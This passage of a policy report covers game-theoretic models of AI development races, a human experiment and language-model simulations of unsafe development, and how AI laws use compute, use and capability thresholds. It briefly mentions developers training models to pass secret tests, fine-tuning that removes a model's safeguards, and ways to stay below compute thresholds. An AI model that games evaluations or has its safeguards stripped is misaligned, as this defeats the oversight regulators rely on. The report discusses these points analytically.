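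Gan counts only the losses of the three laboratories. Including the public's losses would change the result much less than it does in the race model, because a catastrophe would destroy the laboratories, so they already have a strong joint reason to be cautious. Only 6 percentage points of risk remain under the common rule. But many harms don't affect the company that causes them. A model that helps criminals commit fraud can cost the public billions while its maker's profits keep rising, and a rule that served only the laboratories' interests would be far too lenient in such cases.

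### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Staying out of the AI race offers a company little protection if a disaster would hit it anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the number of firms is above a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

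Suppose each of four firms would lose 100 units in a disaster and gain 60 from winning the race without one. If all four race, the probability of disaster is 50%, and each firm has an equal chance of winning. A firm that races expects to gain 7.5 units from the prize and lose 50 from the disaster, a net loss of 42.5. If it withdraws, the other three carry on and the probability falls only to 45%, so it expects to lose 45. All four therefore race, although each would be better off if nobody did. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

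This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits would relieve the pressure to match their rivals. So a regulator shouldn't assume that a company's request for regulation is insincere or that its continued investment proves the danger is small.

The number of firms also determines whether limits on resources help. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This raises the risk when there are many firms but can lower it when there are few, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

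Gan also finds that additional competitors increase the danger. Two racing laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for three and 81% for four. If each additional laboratory adds its own danger, the existing ones may slow down somewhat, but the total danger still rises in the calculated cases. Together with the race model's results for larger groups, this makes the number of competitors one of the better-supported criteria for deciding where rules are needed. The exception that Armstrong and colleagues found applies only when teams know their own skill but not that of others.

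### Firms that can respond to each other

In the models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues, each developer chooses its pace or its precautions once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than the threshold.

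A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find three possible outcomes:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

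With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it is large when a rival's progress badly damages a firm. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and makes pacing easier to sustain.

These ranges resemble the zones of the race model, with an important difference in the middle range, where both firms earn more by pacing and each is willing to pace if it expects the other to. These firms need assurance about each other more than punishment, and a regulator might provide that assurance by getting both to commit on the same day. Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more by racing, so the case for a rule rests on losses to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took such losses into account.

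Assurance requires each firm to know about its rival's progress. If firms can keep a new model secret until they release it, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In part of the range where pacing is possible, pacing then lasts only if the delay between developing and releasing a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could solve this problem by reporting progress before release.

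Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are but can't respond to what those rivals later do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms learn when a rival stops holding back and can speed up in response, which discourages the rival from doing so. A regulator could take both findings into account by having inspectors report whether each company is keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how close each one is to winning.

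### Restraining one developer or all of them

A regulator with a small staff might want to supervise only the leading developer. Whether this is enough depends largely on how the other developers respond.

In the race model, regulating only one of the two developers works badly. At a setback risk of 0.6, the developer that has to take precautions earns 1.8 units a round, while its unrestrained rival earns 60.5. Expected losses to outsiders fall by half because only one developer is careless instead of two, but the rival has no reason to become more careful, and other developers will copy it.

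Restraint works much better under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, although they do not examine this case. If two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, and μ and enmity both equal 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 when unregulated, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If a regulator holds one team to full safety, the other can be more careful and still expect to win. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the probability of disaster falls to 12%. The restrained team's chance of winning, however, drops from a half to a third.

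Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. A small slowdown by one laboratory may even lead the others to speed up, if the prize is small compared with what they keep regardless of who wins. Voluntary promises to slow down would not last, because each laboratory would gain by breaking them. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, does not limit speed.

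Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They explain in a UChicago Harris article that if one company can convincingly commit to safer development, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. A cautious AI project with government support could have a similar effect. A rule that binds one company may be more convincing than that company's own promise.

Fudenberg and Koh show how the same act of restraint can succeed or fail. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, within the range where both racing and pacing are equilibria. The leading firm slows to the pace of the safety threshold and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both remain safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had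 raced from the start.

Supervising only one developer is most promising when its rivals can see that it has slowed down and would themselves be harmed by the same disaster. If the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, rivals don't have that reason to slow down too, and a rule that doesn't cover them mostly affects which company causes the damage.

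## Do people and language models behave as the models predict?

The race model can sort projects only if real developers respond to speed, danger and prizes roughly as the simulated ones do. Nobody has tested this on companies. The closest evidence is an experiment published in July 2026 in which people played a version of the race for money. Older experiments show how much people copy higher earners, and several research teams have had AI language models play similar games.

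### Paired races for money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each participant represented a company in a technological race against another participant chosen at random. In every round, both chose between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average and participants could not plan around a known final round.

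Each round also brought in some income, in units of an experimental currency.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

These figures come from the race model's formulas, with a round benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no detection. Whoever had taken more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and participants who tied split it. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

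Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected attitudes to risk to influence people's choices. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

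The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. This group played unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either of the other two groups in a direct comparison. But 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in analyses that adjust for nationality and other personal characteristics and account for how paired participants influence each other.

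### How the result bears on the three zones

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the race model puts a setback risk of 10% in the innovation zone, 60% in the dilemma zone and 90% in the compliance zone. It therefore predicts that unsafe development will be common at the first two levels and rare at the third. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes, treating participants as independent, suggests that raising the risk from 60% to 90% changed unsafe play by no more than about 7 percentage points in either direction.

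The experiment's payoffs and race length differ from those of the main example, but not by enough to explain this. Over nine rounds with no setbacks, two safe participants would earn 59 units each, and two unsafe ones 68 each. If only one played unsafe, that participant would earn 121.6 and the safe one 5.4. Applying the race model's two comparisons to these figures gives boundaries of 0.13 and 0.66 instead of 0.33 and 0.78, so the three groups still fall in three different zones.

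The rule for setbacks is a better explanation. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival plays unsafe in all nine rounds. A participant who does the same will tie and earn 6.8 units on average, after allowing for setbacks. One who plays safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight will finish half a step behind, avoid the setback and earn 16.6 units. Since a participant can earn more by playing unsafe in most rounds and narrowly losing than by tying, a high rate of unsafe play doesn't prove that people ignored the danger.

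The result also does not refute the race model's account of the long run. The model's imaginary developers compare their earnings with those of many others and change strategy repeatedly, while each participant played a single race against a single rival. But the result does count against using the boundaries to predict how newcomers will behave. This is a serious limitation for a regulator who wants to sort projects early, because most developers in a new kind of race will be newcomers.

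### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the findings need a new experiment to confirm them. The next table gives the coefficients from their fullest statistical model. The last column converts each coefficient into a probability of playing unsafe, for a participant who would otherwise do so half the time, after a round in which both sides played safe.

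| Circumstance | Coefficient | Chance of an unsafe move | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 65% | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Participant is one step behind | 0.296 | 57% | Barely (p = 0.048) |
| Participant played unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 55% | Marginal (p below 0.1) |
| Participant played unsafe in the previous round | −0.193 | 45% | No |
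| Maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | −0.191 | 45% | No |

A rival's unsafe move was thus associated with a larger change in behaviour than an 80-point increase in the maximum risk was. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reproduced these coefficients almost exactly from the same data. They also fitted a different kind of model, in which the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14%.

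The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* overstates the paper's evidence on race position. The coefficient in the table applies only after both sides have played safe. After a round in which only the participant played unsafe, the effect reverses, and being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. A simpler analysis that assumes the same effect in every situation finds no significant effect of position.

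The size of the effect of the rival's move is also uncertain. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, so each player's unsafe moves would tend to follow the other's without being caused by them. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's move falls from 0.607 to 0.282 and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Even the fullest model explains little of the variation from one choice to the next.

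### A revised model with four strategies

Many participants opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added this strategy to the three in the original race model. It does very well against developers that always take precautions. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it plays unsafe once, faces a 10% chance of a setback and wins the whole prize by half a step. It earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. In the original model's main example, one unsafe round out of 100 would win the prize with a setback risk of at most 1%.

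Always taking precautions is therefore not an equilibrium in the revised model at any of the three levels of risk. When the risk is high, safety depends on conditionally safe developers, which skip precautions if a rival starts by skipping them, so that the rival can't win easily.

If developers nearly always copy whoever earns more, the most common strategy at 10% is to always play unsafe. At 60%, it is to play unsafe first and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to be conditionally safe. Pham and colleagues give the corresponding rates of unsafe play as 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%. The predicted drop comes between 60% and 90%, where the participants' behaviour did not change.

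To match the experiment, the researchers had to make payoffs matter far less in the model. In the best-fitting version, a developer has only a 0.62 probability of copying a rival that earns 50 units more, and tries a strategy at random 5% of the time. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common and half of all moves would be unsafe, which is close to the 56% observed in two of the groups. The revised model is therefore compatible with the data mainly because it allows for a lot of noise, and with that noise there is no sharp boundary that a regulator could use to separate one kind of race from another.

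### Whether people copy success

The race experiment could not test the Fermi rule, the race model's formula for how players copy success, because participants never saw how other pairs had done. Responding to a rival's last move is different from copying whoever is most successful.

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma provide a more direct test. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) put 400 students into groups of 16. In most groups, each student played 25 rounds against the same four neighbours and could compare payoffs with them. At first, 62% of choices were consistent with copying the most successful neighbour, and by the last round about 85% were. Students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy the more that neighbour earned, as the Fermi rule predicts.

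The students also experimented much more than developers do in the race model. They switched about a quarter of the time even when all four neighbours were making the same choice as them. If developers experimented as often as these students, a population of 100 unsafe developers would contain about 25 safe ones after everyone had reconsidered once. Precautions would then catch on almost immediately at a setback risk of 0.9, where 16 safe developers are enough to tip the population, but not at 0.7, where about 80 are needed.

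People's choices can match an imitation rule even if they aren't imitating anyone. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found that about 75% of choices matched those of the best-paid neighbour, but that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who preferred to defect would have looked like an imitator. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a similar match of over 70%. However, in its simulations of players who always copied the best neighbour, cooperation either vanished or became nearly universal, and never settled at the level seen in people.

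Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, got around this problem by letting 80 participants see their neighbours' earnings and showing another 64 only their neighbours' moves. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both groups, but participants who could see earnings tended to imitate neighbours who were doing better, and did so more when the gap was larger. This is reasonable support for the copying rule among students who see one another's exact earnings every few seconds. But companies rarely know what a rival has saved by skipping a test, and they can't change their development methods instantly.

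### Language models in the same roles

Several teams have used language models as players, which is much cheaper than recruiting executives. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large play games with the payoffs that Alalawi and colleagues had used. In each game, one model played the user, the developer and the regulator. The games lasted either one round or ten.

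The language models' behaviour often departed from the theory. If users cannot see a regulator's reputation, the theory usually predicts that they will adopt unsafe products that nobody inspects. In most one-round games, users played by GPT-4o refused to adopt, while regulators played by GPT-4o enforced the rules more often than predicted. If users can see the regulator's reputation and adopt only when it is good, the theory predicts safe products when enforcement is cheap and a breakdown in cooperation when it is expensive. With the same payoffs, GPT-4o mostly cooperated in both cases and Mistral Large mostly failed to cooperate in either. Their results therefore support opposite conclusions about whether selective users make AI safer.

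GPT-4o and Mistral Large still behaved differently when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds without information on reputation, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative, while those played by Mistral Large cooperated less at first and then recovered. The researchers suggest that the models respond both to the payoffs and to attitudes to regulation learned from their training text, but did not test this.

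*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added commentators who could investigate either developers or regulators. When commentators investigated developers, the same two language models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Developers mostly took precautions, and regulators did nothing because they were no longer needed. When commentators investigated regulators, the regulators still mostly failed to enforce the rules, contrary to the theory.

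The instructions may have contributed to this. They describe two courses of action for each role but label the choices only "Option A" and "Option B", without explaining which is which. For developers, regulators and users, the description lists Option B's action first. A model that assumed the first action was Option A would have misread three of the four roles, unless it worked out the right meaning from the payoffs.

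Pham and colleagues had seven newer models play the July 2026 race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe play fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%.

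Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate was 33%, so it must also have played safe at 60%, where the four-strategy model predicts that almost everyone will play unsafe. At every level, it chose what gave the pair the highest combined payoff. This may be easier for two copies of one model than for two competing companies, because the copies tend to make the same choice.

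Individual language models also showed less variety than people. Pham and colleagues identified eleven typical patterns of play, which covered 87% of the individual records. The human participants showed all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5's records all fell into two.

Small changes in the instructions could matter more than the danger. Telling a model to be very tolerant of risk instead of very averse to it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The check did not include the newer models, which may well do better.

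These simulations are therefore weak evidence about firms. A regulator could get almost any answer by changing the language model or its instructions, and a language model has no investors, insurers or lawyers to restrain it. The results would be more relevant if companies started letting AI agents make development decisions, but the regulator would then need to test the specific agents those companies used.

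### Competitive position as a criterion for sorting

If people respond more to their rivals than to the danger, two projects with the same technical risk may need different amounts of supervision. Suppose two companies are developing software to guide surgical robots, and skipping the final round of tests would be equally dangerous for both. One is comfortably ahead, while the other has just seen a competitor launch without finishing its tests. In the race model all developers are identical, so both companies would fall into the same category, but the experiment suggests inspecting the second one first. This also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it.

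A regulator could observe much of this without estimating the probability of a disaster. Product launches, market shares and penalties for skipped tests are often public, and they can change within weeks while the technical risk stays the same. A regulator that discovers a violation at one company could inspect its closest competitors, because a rival's unsafe move is the best-supported predictor in the experiment. The case for watching companies that have fallen behind more closely is weaker, because participants who were behind at the end of the race had no setback to fear, while a faulty product can still ruin a company in second place.

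The experiment cannot show how much supervision of this kind would achieve. Every participant had one rival and played under the same rules of competition, so Fernández Domingos and Han did not test whether reducing competitive pressure makes people more careful. The races averaged fewer than ten rounds, and a person with two minutes to decide and a £2 prize to win may behave very differently from a company whose engineers, managers and lawyers argue for months over a product worth billions. Careless participants also could not hurt anyone outside the race. For now, competitive position is a reasonable way to decide which of several similarly dangerous projects to inspect first, but it can't replace an estimate of the danger.

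## Measurable stand-ins for risk in laws and proposals

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a company can find out which of the Act's rules cover its product without estimating either. It checks what the product is for and, if it trains large models, how much computation the training used. Most other AI laws also rely on such stand-ins, because regulators have to act before there are any accidents to count and companies need to know in advance which rules they will face. The AI Futures Project's proposal to cap each company's monthly risk would do without stand-ins, but it would need a risk estimate that both the regulator and the company accept.

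Like the AI Act, drink-driving laws use a measurable stand-in for risk. Police officers cannot measure how dangerously someone will drive, but they can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, and two officers with working devices will get the same reading. The limit catches some drivers who would have driven safely and misses others who are sober but dangerously tired.

Current laws and proposals use five main stand-ins for the danger of an AI project.

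| Stand-in | When a regulator can know it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | When the developer decides what the product is for | The AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses |
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | The AI Act and state laws in California and New York |
| Tested capability | After at least part of the training | AI companies' own safety policies |
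| Size of the developer | At any time, from its accounts | California's law |
| Subject of the research | Before work starts, from the project proposal | An index of biological AI tools |

### Field of use

In a February 2020 white paper, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed sorting AI by use. An application would normally count as high-risk only if serious harm was likely in its sector, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also dangerous. Software that schedules hospital appointments would not face the strict rules, despite being used in health care, because a fault in it would rarely injure anyone.

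The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists particular uses and products instead. The next table shows its classes and when the rules for each start to apply. The information comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

| Class | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Scoring people on their social behaviour; inferring employees' emotions; collecting faces from the internet indiscriminately to build recognition databases | 2 February 2025 |
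| Banned by the latest amendments | Making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent; making child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Choosing job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit, assessing asylum claims | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | Safety components of lifts, toys or medical devices that need outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
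| Transparency duties only | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| No specific duties | Spam filters, most video games | – |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk products by a year. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponements to delays in technical standards and national systems of supervision, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

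The delay has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly. Hiring software for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules permanently if its design never changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

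Developers also decide for themselves whether some systems must follow the strict rules. A system on the list of high-risk uses is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or tidies up work that a person has already finished. The developer records this assessment and registers the system, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. For products, the amendments added a similar distinction between software that provides convenience, such as predicting where a lift will be needed to shorten waiting times, and safety components, such as software whose failure could injure passengers.

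The Act largely exempts scientific research. It does not cover AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university team can therefore train a program to find tumours and try it on stored scans without following the Act, but a test on patients in a working clinic falls outside the exemption for work before release. The Act thus does little to sort research projects, which headlines said the race model would do. It also excludes systems with exclusively military purposes, so missile guidance software comes under none of its classes.

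Han and colleagues object that classifying AI projects by use alone leaves out competition between developers. Suppose two companies make software that screens job applicants, and five others make similar software in a country where the national employment agency will choose a single supplier. A rule based on use would treat all seven products the same. But at a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.85, the race model puts the pair in the compliance zone and the group of five in the dilemma zone, so only the race among the five needs regulation.

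The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that field of use is a poor criterion. A product's field of use is a good guide to who will be hurt if it fails, which the race model leaves out. A fault in applicant-screening software harms people who never chose the product, however many companies make it. A regulator could use the field of use to judge what outsiders stand to lose, and the number of competitors to judge whether developers will take precautions on their own.

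Lists of uses also misclassify some systems. An evening school's vocabulary trainer that tracks each learner's errors and picks the next lesson probably counts as high-risk because it evaluates learning and profiles people, although the worst likely outcome is a poorly chosen lesson. A companion chatbot for lonely people is not on the high-risk list. Its maker mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless the chatbot manipulates them or exploits their vulnerability in ways that the Act bans.

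### Training compute

A model that can write code, give medical advice and draft contracts has no single field of use. The AI Act adds a "systemic risk" class for general-purpose models like this that have "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (additions or multiplications of numbers). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

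A rough formula gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For every token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

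| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's "Model A" | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Hypothetical small model | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Hypothetical medium model | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical large model | 600 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

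PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the figures for Model A, which match the formula. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines, issued in July 2025, also allow developers to estimate compute from their hardware. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with only 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100 chip-hours and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It used nearly nine times as much compute as Model A, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute. These figures also imply that each chip performed about 490 trillion operations per second. At that speed, and at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million and one of 10^26 about $114 million, not counting staff or failed experiments.

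The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also use the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 counts operations from the original training and any later modifications together.

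Compute has practical advantages over most other measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a developer has to plan a large training run months in advance, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before the model exists. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all developers, since only a few companies can afford such runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that data centre operators may be able to check a developer's figures. It still advises against using compute alone, because compute predicts risk poorly. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different risks if ten researchers use one and a billion people use the other.

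### How many models will cross a line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. Suppose ten developers each release one model a year. The largest model takes 10^26 operations to train, and each of the others takes half as much as the one ranked above it. Four of the ten exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations. If every developer uses four times as much compute each following year, six models exceed the threshold in the second year and eight in the third, for a total of 18 over the three years. Such a forecast requires estimates of how fast the largest training runs are growing and how much less compute the other developers use.

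*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from real models.

| Line | Publicly available models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above the European threshold grows more than fivefold in this forecast, and the number above the American threshold grows about fortyfold. An office that could examine two models closely would need many more staff to do the same for 81. The upper end of each range is also about three times the lower end, which would make it hard for a regulator to plan its budget several years ahead.

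A threshold that moves with the largest training run avoids this growth. In the ten-developer example, a rule for models that use at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute would cover four models every year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects thresholds to rise so that they affect only a small number of systems. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law.

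Efficiency gains, however, are a reason to lower the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. Suppose a model needs 10^25 operations to become good at breaking into computer networks, and the requirement falls to a third each year. After three years, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with about 4 × 10^23 operations. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold each year, a threshold that started at 10^25 and rose with them would be 6.4 × 10^26, more than 1,700 times the amount needed to build that model.

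Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on which danger it is worried about. Raising it makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities that no model has had before, or if defences improve as fast as attacks. If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, the regulator has to lower the threshold as that ability takes less computing power to achieve. The threshold will then cover a growing number of harmless models, eventually including some trained on ordinary office computers.

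### Work after training

A developer can also make a model more capable after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on selected examples. This typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that threshold is 10^25 operations. A typical fine-tuning run would use less than 3 × 10^23, under a thirtieth of the threshold, so the company would not become responsible as a provider even if the run removed the model's safeguards.

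Developers can also improve a model by letting it do more calculation each time someone uses it, known as inference compute. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each token it writes. Working through a problem in 50,000 tokens instead of answering in 500 therefore takes a hundred times as much calculation, and may let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference. Even the most technically detailed defence of the European threshold that it discusses treats enforcement for inference compute as an open problem.

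*Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold. Besides fine-tuning and heavy inference, a developer can reuse parts of existing models or enlarge one it already has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. These are ordinary engineering methods that save money, so a developer may end up below the threshold without trying to evade it.

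Regulating by a compute threshold misclassifies models in both directions. A developer with poor data might spend 1.2 × 10^25 operations on a model that performs no better than a rival's model trained with 4 × 10^24, and only the wasteful developer would have to meet the systemic-risk rules. It could argue that its model poses no such risk, but the AI Act accepts this argument only "exceptionally". A small model that learned through distillation to write malicious software as well as its much larger teacher would fall below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the Commission learns what the model can do.

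### Tested capability

That power exists because the AI Act's criterion is capability, and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Testing what a model can do gives a closer measure of danger than counting the operations used to train it, and works equally well for efficient and wasteful developers. Several large AI companies classify their own models by capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability levels that trigger stronger security and limits on release.

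The same paper criticizes these policies because they set out what a developer has to do as its models become more capable, but include little about which customers may use them. It proposes using the same test results to decide who gets access. Under this proposal, an anonymous subscriber would not automatically get the same biological capabilities from a model as a hospital laboratory would.

Capability tests come later than compute estimates, because a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it. Their results also depend on how hard testers try. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do the task, but one who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of seeing the model succeed at least once. A rule based on capability therefore has to specify the number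 of attempts, the tools the model may use and the amount of inference compute. Otherwise, two honest testers could put the same model in different classes.

The US government's examination of new models also depends on their capability, but outsiders cannot see how. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's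 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Governments have a good reason to keep some test questions secret: developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for deciding which models to test. If those criteria are secret, developers cannot tell whether their next model will need a review, and researchers cannot check whether the government is examining the right models.

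Even a public and accurate capability test would misclassify some projects. A public health laboratory might have a model that excels at answering expert questions about viruses but runs only on a secure computer used by a dozen staff. The test would flag it, although hardly anyone could misuse it. No test of dangerous capability would flag a simple program that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, but if the program were wrong about 1% of a million honest claimants, 10,000 people could lose their income.

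### Size of the developer

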